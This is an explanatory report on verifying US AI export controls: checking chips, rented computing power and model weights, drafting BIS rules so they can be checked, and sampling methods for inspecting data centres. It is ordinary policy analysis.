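# Verifying AI export controls and detecting the theft of model weights between countries

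## What has to be verified: chips, rented computing power and model weights

Export controls on artificial intelligence (AI) are laws that require a licence to send listed chips, software or technology to certain places or users, or for certain uses. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) defines verification as obtaining information that determines "with a high degree of confidence" whether someone has violated the controls. It divides verification into checking where a chip is, who uses it, and what they use it for.

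The most familiar case is a government that has licensed a shipment and wants to know where the goods went. A more distant one is an agreement between states to limit AI, with each checking the others. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that such an agreement would depend on checks, because a state that holds back alone may fall behind and so has little reason to hold back unless it can see that its rivals are doing the same. Many of the tools apply to both cases, but a sovereign state, unlike a company, controls the roads, records and police around its data centres.

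### Weights, chips and computing power

A large AI model, like those behind chatbots, consists of a very long list of numbers called the model weights. In training, a program runs huge amounts of text through the model, repeatedly comparing the output with what it should have been and adjusting the weights slightly. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, means computing an answer to a question with the weights held fixed. Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and AI chips such as Nvidia's H100 do many of those multiplications at once.

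Training a model costs far more than running it. The research organisation RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). At that price, GPT-4's training bill would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. These models are old and prices have changed since, but a gap that wide explains why someone would steal weights. A thief avoids the training run, the data collection and the research behind both. According to RAND, the thief then needs only the model's architecture (the plan of how the weights fit together), which might be inferred from the weights themselves, and enough computing power to run the model. The thief also escapes any monitoring and usage limits the developer had imposed.

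States restrict chips because a rival needs them in bulk to train leading models and to run them for many users. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists harms that include offensive cyber operations and mass surveillance. Renting computing power over a network raises the same worry, since the customer can use the chips wherever they are located. BIS (2026) issued a rule on rented chips in November 2026, with the stated purpose of stopping companies from getting round the chip controls through data centres in third countries.

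Controls on model weights have been less settled. In January 2025, BIS's *New Framework Advances AI Innovation While Protecting U.S. National Security* announced controls on "certain closed" weights, meaning weights that the developer has not published. BIS never enforced that rule, and the November 2026 rule rescinds it. China, meanwhile, is considering new export controls. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that a draft from the Ministry of Commerce would ban the export of AI tools able to attack critical infrastructure, and might also restrict the overseas deployment of language models that officials judge "world-leading".

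Verification also affects how broad a control has to be. A government that cannot tell how buyers use their chips has little choice but to block sales to whole countries, which restricts harmless uses along with military ones. Baker and colleagues argue that sellers could earn more, without reducing security, if someone could check how customers use exported chips.

### Four routes across a border

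The oldest route is smuggling, usually by diversion, in which a permitted buyer in a permitted country receives the goods lawfully, or appears to, and then passes them on. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that in August 2026 prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people, including a senior manager at Nvidia, over 130 servers containing some of the company's most advanced chips. The US government had counted 17 defendants in six investigations by November 2026, with alleged smuggling worth billions of dollars, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. These are charges, not convictions, and they are a poor guide to the total because they exclude undetected smuggling.

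A company that cannot buy chips may be able to rent them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this "remote access" as using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre without receiving the chips or any software or technology, so only data crosses the border. For years BIS told cloud companies that its rules did not cover this service, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The November 2026 rule departs from that advice for large-scale access by companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China or certain other places.

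Model weights can reach another country in three ways. A spy can copy them over a network or an employee can carry them out on a drive; security engineers call both exfiltration. A lawful holder can transfer them by installing the model in a foreign data centre or licensing it to a foreign partner. The developer can also publish them. Leung (2026), in *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*, explains that anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, while customers of a closed model can only send it questions through a paid interface. Once a model is published, there is nothing left to verify, and RAND excludes such models from its security advice because guarding particular copies no longer has any value.

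The fourth route, distillation, needs no access to the weights. A developer puts many questions to a strong "teacher" model, often needing no more than an ordinary customer account, and trains a smaller "student" model on the answers. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters review published in The Straits Times, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records that document the practice in both industry and universities. The reporters note that distillation is not illegal, that it is also common outside China, and that it cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced chips. It can, however, put selected skills into a system that is cheaper to run. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the three US security agencies accused six China-based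 firms of distillation on an industrial scale.

These routes can partly replace one another. A firm that cannot buy chips has more reason to rent computing power, and one that can do neither has more reason to distil an existing model. The routes can also be combined, because a thief who wants to offer a stolen model to millions of users still needs a large stock of chips. A regime that checks only one route, however well, may mostly push people to the others.

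### How big is a weight file?

The size of a weight file is the number of weights (also called parameters) multiplied by the storage each one takes. For a model of one trillion parameters at one byte each:

10¹² parameters × 1 byte = 10¹² bytes = 1 terabyte

Two bytes per parameter would double this estimate, and half a byte would halve it. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has one trillion parameters, and its files total 958.52 gigabytes (Willison, 2025, *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*), within five per cent of the estimate. Its successor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, but the download is only 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), or about 0.56 bytes per parameter. The likely explanation is the compressed number format listed in Moonshot AI's model description, *Kimi K3*.

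One of the largest published models fits on a portable drive from an ordinary shop. A terabyte takes a little over two hours to transfer over a connection of one gigabit per second.

RAND draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact, arguing that files this large make copying easier to monitor or prevent. It has a point, because an engineer can memorize a model's architecture but not a trillion numbers, and a terabyte leaving a guarded network should show up in the traffic records. The size helps a defender who controls the network's exits and keeps good logs, but it doesn't help a customs officer inspecting a suitcase.

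A thief can also run the stolen model for one person or a small team without a data centre. Awni Hannun, a software developer cited by Willison, reported that a compressed version of Kimi K2 ran at a usable speed on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each.

### Moving a chip and copying a file

A chip can only be in one place, so diverting chips leaves a site with fewer than its operator has declared. Suppose an operator has received 10,000 chips, scrapped 200 and lawfully moved 300 to another site. The building should hold 9,500. If an inspector counts 9,370, she knows that 130 are missing, even if she doesn't know where they went.

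Smugglers can use fake servers to hide the absence of real ones. US prosecutors alleged in 2026 that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro had set up non-working replicas, with serial-number stickers, in place of servers already on their way to China. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should test whether the equipment works and check the labels for signs of tampering.

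Attestation does part of this electronically. The manufacturer puts a secret key into each chip and keeps a record that lets others recognise that key's signature. An inspector sends the chip a fresh random number, the chip returns it with a signature that only the secret key can produce, and the inspector checks the signature against the record. A box with a copied sticker fails this test. In some designs the signed reply also includes a fingerprint of the software loaded on the chip. A valid reply shows that a particular chip exists and works, but it doesn't by itself reveal which country the chip is in. The whole method also depends on the key staying secret. Baker and colleagues see severe security problems, including untrusted suppliers, when states rely on chip features to check each other, and they think insecure chips might need replacing.

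Inspectors seldom test every chip, so an inspection has a detection probability, which is the chance that it finds a violation of a stated size if there is one. If the owner of 1,000 declared chips has secretly sold 50 and replaced them with dummies, an inspector who tests 20 at random, and can recognise a dummy, has about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the owner has sold and replaced only one chip, her chance is 2 per cent. The figure is of little use until someone decides how large a violation matters. Nuclear inspectors work the same way. *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation* estimates detection probabilities for diversions of between zero and two "significant quantities". A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material that could be enough for a bomb.

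This reasoning fails for weights, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged, including its size and its digital fingerprint (a short number computed from the whole contents). An inspector who visits the developer finds the same intact file whether or not somebody has copied it, so even a thorough inventory cannot show that no copy exists. Inspectors also can't dismiss a single copy as a minor loss, as they could one missing chip in a thousand, because it contains the entire model.

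Because copies of model weights cannot be counted, verification has to rely on indirect evidence. Access records and outgoing traffic may reveal a theft, a review of the developer's defences may show how hard one would have been, and a suspiciously similar model may turn up abroad. Each can support a finding that a theft happened or was unlikely, but none can rule out a second copy on an offline drive. This also limits the remedy. A government can recover a diverted chip, but watching a thief delete a stolen file does not show that he has no other copies.

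When a customer rents computing power, the chips stay in place and all of them pass attestation. The customer takes only computation, and once that is finished, the traces are in the provider's accounts and in what the provider knows about the customer. This is the reason for know-your-customer checks, in which a seller inquires into who a buyer is, who owns it and what it will do with the goods. Such checks can uncover a restricted company behind an innocent-looking one by following corporate filings. Avellar and Grunewald consider them good for screening before a sale but useless for continuous monitoring afterwards. For rented chips, BIS now expects exporters to keep records of the checks that foreign data centres make on their own customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

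### Correct, complete, and provable to others

Most verification begins with a declaration, in which the inspected party lists what it has and where. Inspectors then have to check that the declaration is correct, meaning that the listed items are there and match their descriptions. They also have to check that it is complete, meaning that nothing is missing from the list, which is usually harder.

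The distinction comes from nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, has restated that it has both the right and the obligation to verify correctness and completeness (IAEA 2013). Inspectors used to start from the material a state had reported, but in 1991 the agency uncovered a covert weapons programme in Iraq, which showed why completeness matters. In 1995 its board reaffirmed that inspections should cover completeness too, according to a chronology by the US Department of Energy (2021). According to an article in the IAEA's own bulletin, nobody can deal effectively with completeness without a high level of cooperation from the state concerned. This is a problem because a state with something to hide has the least reason to cooperate.

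Baker and colleagues apply the distinction to AI. To establish correctness, a verifier would check that models and their outputs were produced as the developer claims and have the properties the rules require. To establish completeness, the verifier would have to account for all the work done in known data centres and show that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. Baker and colleagues limit this to operations that use thousands of chips for months. A stolen model running on a handful of machines would fall far below that scale, so even a verifier who fully succeeded on these terms would learn little about stray copies of weights.

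A verifier may also be quite sure of a violation but unable to prove it to others. Intelligence agencies can collect evidence on all of these questions, but other governments will find that evidence hard to check, and the agencies may not want to reveal how they got it. Domestic cases have a milder form of this problem. The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, in 2024 over possible chip diversion. Its agents carried out an on-site check in June 2025, and in November 2026 the government confirmed a criminal investigation without announcing charges. Megaspeed says it complies with all laws, as Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* reports, and The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas* notes that such investigations can end without charges. A treaty could ease the burden of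 proof somewhat by making refusal of an inspection a violation in itself, and nuclear practice already treats refusal as a sign of guilt.

Prosecutors and reporters have documented chip smuggling and distillation at length, but there is little public evidence on the theft of weights. In 2024, RAND knew of one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked and could not be recovered. Thefts may be rare, or victims may not have noticed or disclosed them. In 2026, Avellar and Grunewald still described international AI agreements as a future prospect, and they suggest using the enforcement of chip controls to test the methods such agreements would need.

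## Writing a rule that can be checked

How well a rule can be verified depends a good deal on its wording, because an inspector can only prove a breach of the rule as written. Three rules that BIS issued between January 2025 and November 2026 show this. One concerned how a developer had trained a model, another chips awaiting shipment to China, and the latest who rents computing power from data centres abroad.

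### A limit on training operations

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule in the last days of the Biden administration. Most of it dealt with chips, but it also added an entry for model weights, numbered 4E091, to the list of items that need an export licence. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), the entry covered closed weights if the developer had used more than 10²⁶ operations (individual additions and multiplications) to train the model. Exporters would have needed a licence to send such weights to any country. Companies based in the United States and 18 partner countries could have used an exception if they kept the weights in a facility with certain security measures.

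BIS picked the number of operations as a stand-in for a model's performance. A developer can estimate that number before training begins, which makes the rule fairly easy to obey. An inspector has more trouble, because training doesn't write a tally of operations into the weights. Engineers usually estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a model of one trillion parameters that uses all of them on every token, the limit falls at about 16.7 trillion training tokens. Training it on 16 trillion tokens would take 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations and require no licence, while training it on 17 trillion would take 1.02 × 10²⁶ and require one. The two resulting files would have the same size and format, so an inspector could not reliably tell from them which model the rule covered. She could read the number of parameters from either file, but she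 would need training records to find the number of tokens.

Knowing what machines the developer had would narrow the range of possible totals, but it would not show whether the developer exceeded the limit. Suppose the inspector establishes that the developer ran 20,000 H100 chips for 100 days. At full speed they would perform about 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations, but real training runs reach only a fraction of full speed. At 40 per cent the total is 6.8 × 10²⁵, well under the limit, and at 60 per cent it is just over. She would also need to know whether the developer spent those 100 days on one model or several.

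Other clauses made the status of a file depend on facts even further from the file itself. A closed model built on an open-weight one came under control only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 per cent of the total, whichever was higher. A company that took an open model trained with 10²⁶ operations and added 2 × 10²⁵ needed no licence, but one that added 5 × 10²⁵ did. BIS also excluded any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best open-weight model. This was sensible, since there is little point in guarding a model when anyone can download an equivalent, but it meant that the limit could rise whenever someone published a better open-weight model. Somebody would have to estimate the size of the rise, so an exporter and an inspector could honestly disagree about where the limit stood on a given day.

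The rule would also have covered weights that foreign developers trained on US-controlled chips, and the logs of that training would have been in another country. BIS never had to try any of this. When it formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, it removed both 4E091 and the provision on foreign-trained weights (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

A transfer of weights can still break US law. Unpublished weights from an American developer are probably still software or technology within BIS's general jurisdiction, even without an entry of their own. If so, the developer needs a licence to send them to a weapons programme, to certain military users or to companies on BIS's blacklist, as it would for most other goods. Sanctions forbid nearly all such transfers to countries like Iran and North Korea. Stealing weights is a crime whether or not exporting them needs a licence,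 because the Economic Espionage Act punishes the theft of trade secrets, more heavily when the thief means to benefit a foreign government. Selling closed weights to a civilian company abroad probably needs no licence in most cases. However, a rule about chips contains a narrower control on weights.

### Testing chips before they leave

In January 2026, BIS loosened its policy on selling chips to China and Macau. It had been reviewing applications under a presumption of denial, meaning it would normally refuse them. Officials now judge each application on its merits if the chip is no more powerful than roughly an Nvidia H200 and the exporter meets a list of conditions (BIS, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026).

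The main measure of power is total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

989.5 × 16 = 15,832

The H200 has the same TPP. The rule requires a TPP below 21,000 and also limits how fast the chip can exchange data with its memory. Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, is well above the TPP limit.

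Before each shipment, an independent laboratory has to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter stated. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and have no financial stake in the sale. Testing in the United States is a good choice because BIS has full authority there over the goods and the people handling them. But many of these chips are made abroad, and The Computer & Internet Lawyer's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports of Certain Advanced* (2026) expects that exporters would pay a 25 per cent tariff to bring them in for testing.

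The laboratory may test a representative sample from a batch, but BIS set no sample size. If 5 per cent of a large batch were more powerful than declared, a laboratory that tested 60 chips would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. If it tested 10, the chance would be about 40 per cent. The laboratory could call either sample representative. BIS could have removed the doubt about sample size by setting a minimum detection probability, or just a minimum number of chips.

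The volume limit has a different drafting problem, which is that BIS worded it in two ways. In the explanatory part of the rule, BIS wrote that shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50 per cent of the amount of that product shipped to US customers. In the regulation itself, the limit is 50 per cent of the aggregate TPP shipped to US customers "for the same advanced computing commodities". The two limits are the same for a single product. But suppose an exporter applies to sell two chips, one with a TPP of 15,832 and the other of 5,000, and has sold 100,000 of each in the United States. If the limit applies to each product separately, the exporter may send China 50,000 of the stronger chip. If it can pool the TPP of both, it may send about 65,800 of the stronger chip and none of the weaker. BIS may never accept the pooled reading, but an auditor should not have to guess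 which one applies. The figures needed are in sales records, which the exporter already keeps and BIS can demand.

The conditions on remote access are much harder to check. The exporter has to obtain a description of how the Chinese buyer screens its own customers, and give BIS a list of intended remote users who are in, or have a parent company in, China, Russia, Iran or any of five other places. If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must also verify that neither the buyer nor its customers will pass on model weights trained on those chips to anyone not named in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. This remaining control on weights depends on which chips the developer used, and a weight file contains no reliable record of that either. BIS did not include a right to enter the buyer's building, although it can attach conditions to individual licences.

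### Twelve million TPP

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, deals with what happens to chips after delivery. It requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre abroad if the exporter knows that the data centre will supply "a significant volume of computing power" to companies from Macau or the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The rule also covers subsidiaries based elsewhere if their ultimate parent company has its headquarters in one of these places.

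Section 744.24 of the regulations puts a number on "significant": more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, meaning the sum over all the chips concerned. National Law Review (2026) converted this into hardware. For the H100 the sum is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
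| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B300 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

This limit is low. The Diffusion Rule would have let exporters ship 26,900,000 TPP a year to one customer without a licence. At 40 per cent of full speed, 758 H100s would take more than ten years to perform the 10²⁶ operations that would have brought a model under 4E091. So the rule restricts much more than the training of leading models. BIS says it also wants to prevent the running of advanced models, and a few hundred chips are useful for that.

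Installed chips are far easier for an inspector to check than training operations. They have serial numbers, take up space and draw power, and their TPP stays the same however efficiently the operator runs them. An inspector who arrives a month late can still count the chips, but can check a finished training run only through its logs.

The BIS limit covers only the computing power that companies from the listed countries can use. A data centre with 5,000 H100s holds about 79 million TPP, and whether it has crossed the limit depends entirely on its customer accounts. TPP is also a speed, so part-time use can be counted in two ways. Suppose a Chinese company can use 1,500 H100s for 12 hours a day. It has access to 23.7 million TPP during those hours, nearly twice the limit, but its average over the whole day is 11.9 million, just under the limit. The phrase "provide access to" favours counting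 the higher figure, which I think is the only workable reading, but a data centre's lawyer could argue for the average.

Splitting a customer's chips between buildings does not avoid the limit if the sites are "linked", which Holland & Knight describe as connected, physically or digitally, so that they operate as a single pool. Two linked sites with 400 H100s each for the same Chinese customer would exceed the limit. A company that rented 700 H100s from each of five unconnected providers would have 3,500 chips, or 55 million TPP, but on this wording no provider would seem to need a licence. If the customer then used its own software to make the five sites work together, they might become linked without any provider noticing. National Law Review points out a larger gap, which is that the rule does not cover renting chips in a US data centre because they have not left the country.

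BIS also announced a second test. It reads a 2023 rule as already requiring exporters to have a licence if a company from a listed country was the main remote user of a data centre, with more than 50 per cent of the computing power. A Chinese company that uses 240 of the 400 H100s in a small data centre meets only this second test, because it has 60 per cent of the total but just 3.8 million TPP. If it uses 2,000 of 10,000 H100s, it meets only the first test, with 31.7 million TPP but 20 per cent of the total. To apply both tests, an inspector needs to know the data centre's total capacity as well as each customer's use.

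### What the seller has to find out

An exporter needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use, which in US export law includes being aware that the use is highly probable. This test would ordinarily benefit sellers who avoid asking questions, so BIS expects exporters to hold records of customer checks, which must cover whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls a data centre's customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew, unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping.

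This may be the most useful drafting in the rule, because it is much easier to prove that an American seller has no customer records in its files than to prove what a Chinese company did on rented chips in Malaysia. However, a dishonest data centre can supply records that look complete. The inquiry also has to go beyond the names on the contracts, because BIS counts computing power supplied to a customer outside the listed countries if that customer is training models for, or providing them to, a company in one of those countries.

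How chips are used can change after delivery, so exporters who ship them without a licence have to warn the recipient that it will need one before serving restricted customers above the limit. The duty to get a licence then falls on whoever operates or transfers the chips.

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to rank products or posts. The exemption requires the operator to use the computing power exclusively for this purpose, and it requires a report to BIS. Systems that generate new content do not qualify. The exemption is hard to police because the same chips can rank videos at one time and train a language model at another. To verify exclusive use, an inspector would have to know at all times what software the chips were running.

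The new licence requirement for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil is simpler, because it depends mainly on the destination. (Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, but BIS's summary of the rule does not.) Recipients with a US headquarters or parent company are exempt if the supplier reports to BIS every month. National Law Review lists what the reports must contain, including the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. An inspector would want this information before counting the products.

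Data centres that were already serving restricted customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Applying by then is not enough, so whether an operator meets the deadline depends partly on how quickly BIS processes applications.

### Whether BIS can regulate a computing service

BIS may not have the legal power to do all of this. It issued its earlier advice to cloud companies in January 2009 and repeated it in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS later supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers to remote access. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, as Li reported in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access, China's overseas compute plans* (2026), but it had not become law when BIS issued the rule. WilmerHale sees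 the support for the bill as a sign that BIS thought it needed a new statute, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips And Formally Rescinds* (2026).

BIS responds that it is still regulating chips. It calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls" and treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a new transfer of the chips within the country, even if they stay in the same rack.

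That argument is fairly strong for new shipments, since BIS has long refused exports because of how the buyer would use the goods. It is much weaker for chips that arrived before the rule existed. Their location, owner and use have not changed, yet the operator must obtain a licence within 90 days. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which prohibition that licence would lift. The support for the bill is weaker evidence, because an agency can want a clearer statute while believing it already has the power.

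If a court removed the part about existing services, BIS could still demand customer records before the next sale. It would mainly lose control over data centres that needed no more chips. BIS also wants companies that broke the 2023 rule, as it reads that rule, to report themselves. This is a practical problem for data centres that relied on the older advice, because they had little reason in 2024 to record each customer's share of their computing power.

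### The terms a checkable rule needs

A drafter has to decide what the rule covers (the object), how much of it is too much (the threshold), what the inspected party must report (the declaration), what inspectors may see (the right of access), when everyone must act by (the deadline) and what follows a breach (the consequence). The middle column below takes wording or requirements from the three US rules. The right-hand column gives examples of alternatives that an inspector could apply with less argument.

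| Term | In the US rules | Easier to check |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Closed weights trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Chips above a stated TPP, each listed by serial number |
| Threshold | "A significant volume of computing power" | More than 12,000,000 TPP within one customer's reach at any moment, across all providers |
| Declaration | A description of the buyer's customer screening | A monthly list of chips, sites, customers and their parent companies |
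| Right of access | "Any methods it deems appropriate" | Entry to a declared site at two days' notice, to test any server the inspectors choose |
| Deadline | Obtain a licence within 90 days | Apply by day 30, with a decision by day 90 |
| Consequence | "A range of consequences" | Refusing entry is a breach, and shipments stop until inspectors get in |

A precise limit lets operators go right up to it. If the limit is 12,000,000 TPP, a data centre can give a Chinese customer 757 H100s and stay just below it. A vaguer limit might make the data centre more cautious, but BIS would find it harder to prove a breach. A rule can address both problems by setting one threshold for the offence and a lower one above which operators have to report.

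Access for inspectors is the hardest term for the United States to write by itself. BIS can demand records from an American exporter, but an inspector generally needs the consent of the operator and the host government to enter a data centre in another country. Congress has considered requiring location checks on exported chips, in the Chip Security Act, which would replace part of what inspections do. For the rest, BIS relies on foreign data centres wanting to keep buying American chips.

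BIS uses the same leverage on governments. In the November rule, it warns countries that if they tolerate evasion, it may restrict their imports, require new licences for chips or downgrade their status in the US export control system. BIS does not say how much evasion a country would have to tolerate, or who would decide, so a government that wanted to comply could not tell from the rule when it had done enough.

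## Counting declared chips: records, inspections and recalls

If a rule requires operators to list their chips, someone has to check the list against the chips in the building. Avellar and Grunewald describe several ways to do this that a government could introduce within about a year, and they rate each by how hard it is to evade and how much access it requires.

| Method | Who carries it out | Effectiveness | Access required |
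|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | BIS, an accredited auditor or the exporter's own compliance staff | Low | Not invasive |
| Inspecting on site | BIS or an accredited auditor | High | Invasive |
| Inspecting through fixed cameras | BIS or an accredited auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive, during setup only |
| Directing a video walkthrough | BIS or an accredited auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive |
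| Recalling random chips | BIS or an accredited auditor picks the chips and the owner ships them | High | Relatively invasive |

A method rated "high" is hard to evade even for well-funded organisations with links to a state, companies that buy through fronts, and brokers who exist to resell to forbidden customers. A "low" rating means a moderately well-funded evader could defeat the method alone. The two authors based the ratings on their own judgement and did not test any of the methods. The accredited auditors don't exist yet, because BIS has no scheme for approving private inspectors.

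### Following the paperwork

The cheapest check starts with the exporter's files. An auditor picks exported chips at random and follows each one from the manufacturer to the data centre. She compares the licence with the invoice, the purchase order, the buyer's statement of how it will use the chips, and the electronic form that exporters file with the US government before shipping. The parties, quantities and destinations should match. She then looks at records from the journey, such as the carrier's tracking data, the bill of lading (the document that accompanies a cargo) and the receiving warehouse's log.

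Avellar and Grunewald think that language models could do much of the reading. The harder problem is that chips can pass through many sellers. Nvidia sells some chips directly, some through server makers such as Dell and Super Micro, and some through distributors, which usually supply many small resellers around the world. Nvidia is not liable for what a reseller does with the chips unless it knows that the reseller plans to divert them. The foreign reseller is liable under US law, but an auditor may not be able to see its books without help from its government. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore use document checks mainly to confirm that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to prohibited customers.

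An evader can also forge the documents. Even genuine documents only cover the chips up to delivery, so a warehouse log from March is weak evidence of what is in the warehouse in June.

### Inspecting the building

Before an on-site inspection, the operator sends the inspectors its export licence, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks and the logs showing when the chips arrived. It also sends the names and credentials of everyone who will accompany the inspectors. On the day, the inspectors compare a random sample of chips with the list and take photographs that record the time and place. Their report gives the serial numbers they checked, any discrepancies and the operator's explanations.

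The inspectors need a source for the list other than the operator. BIS has figures from licence applications and export filings, but these cover what exporters have shipped over the years, not what is in a particular building now. Its general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs, but foreign data centres that BIS has approved in advance must keep them and report twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could extend this duty to others.

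An inspector without a proper list can still learn something from a visit. If a company has bought 20,000 chips and its only data centre has room for 2,000, she has good reason to investigate.

Site visits take a lot of labour, so Avellar and Grunewald would save them for high-risk exports. An inspector on a short visit also has to decide how many chips to test.

### How many chips to check

Suppose that a share *f* of the declared chips is missing, either because the slot is empty or because it contains a dummy. A chip picked at random is genuine with probability 1 − *f*. In a large stock, *n* chips picked at random are all genuine with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so:

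chance of finding at least one gap = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 5 per cent of the chips are missing and the inspector checks 59, her chance is 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or just over 95 per cent. For other cases, the formula gives these sample sizes:

| Share missing | Checks for a 90% chance | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
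| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip, the inspector needs roughly 3 divided by the missing share in checks. The size of the site hardly matters unless it is small. If 10 chips are missing from a stock of 1,000, she needs 258 checks, compared with 299 at a very large site with the same share missing, because each genuine chip she rules out leaves noticeably fewer to search.

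However, the same percentage is a bigger loss at a bigger site. Five per cent of 500,000 chips is 25,000 chips, and few governments would be happy with a one-in-twenty chance of missing a loss that large. An inspector may prefer to choose a number of missing chips that would matter and calculate how many chips to check from that. BIS's limit for remote access, for example, is equivalent to about 758 H100s. For a 95 per cent chance of detecting a loss of 758 chips, she would need to check about 39 chips at a site with 10,000 and about 394 at a site with 100,000.

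She also has to spread her checks across many servers, because AI chips commonly sit eight to a server and a smuggler is likely to take whole servers. If 5 per cent of the servers are missing and she tests all 56 chips in seven servers, her chance of noticing is only 1 − 0.95⁷, or 30 per cent. She would have a much better chance if she tested one chip in each of 56 servers.

All of this assumes that the inspector chooses the sample and can tell when a chip is missing, but an operator who can stage the inspection may defeat both assumptions. If half the chips are gone and the operator decides which hall she visits, he can show her only genuine chips, and she will find no gap however many she tests. She should therefore draw the serial numbers herself, after she arrives. An operator with two half-empty sites could also move servers from one to the other before each visit, so inspectors would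 need to visit both at once.

Dummies cause a different problem. If *d* is the chance that the inspector recognises a dummy when she checks one, the formula becomes:

chance of finding at least one gap = 1 − (1 − *f* × *d*)ⁿ

If dummies have replaced 5 per cent of the chips and an inspector recognises only one dummy in ten, 59 checks give her a 26 per cent chance of finding at least one. She would need 598 checks to reach the 95 per cent chance that 59 would give if she recognised every dummy. If she only reads labels and the dummies' labels are perfect, *d*, the probability that she recognises a dummy when she checks it, is zero, and she will find none however many chips she checks.

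### Inspecting by video

A video inspection lets an auditor inspect a data centre without travelling to it. In one version, the operator installs fixed cameras in the data centre. Each camera stamps its footage with the time and place, and contains a cryptographic credential that shows which device the footage came from. Each camera is also in view of at least one other, which would record any tampering. The auditor controls the encrypted connection and can ask staff to do something unscripted.

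Where fixed cameras are impractical, an employee can carry a camera through the building while the auditor gives directions. She might tell him to go to a certain rack, open a server, or hold up a code she has just read out.

Avellar and Grunewald worry that an operator could replace the live feed with AI-generated video of a full data centre. Unpredictable requests make this harder. So would laser scanners that detect movement around the chips, a technique borrowed from nuclear inspections, because the operator would have to fool two kinds of sensor at the same time. Finding suitable cameras is also a problem, because the ones nuclear inspectors use are not on sale, and Avellar and Grunewald could not confirm that the most promising commercial model records the time and place.

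The camera's credential shows that the footage is authentic, but the footage could still show a dummy server with the right sticker. The auditor could ask the employee to switch the server on, but she would still be relying on him for the result. A signed reply from the chip would be better evidence.

### Recalling chips at random

BIS could instead pick serial numbers at random from a central register and order the owners to send those chips to the nearest US embassy, consulate or commercial office within 24 to 48 hours. Staff there would check each chip against the records and return it. If a chip arrived late, showed signs of tampering or never arrived, BIS would investigate or send inspectors.

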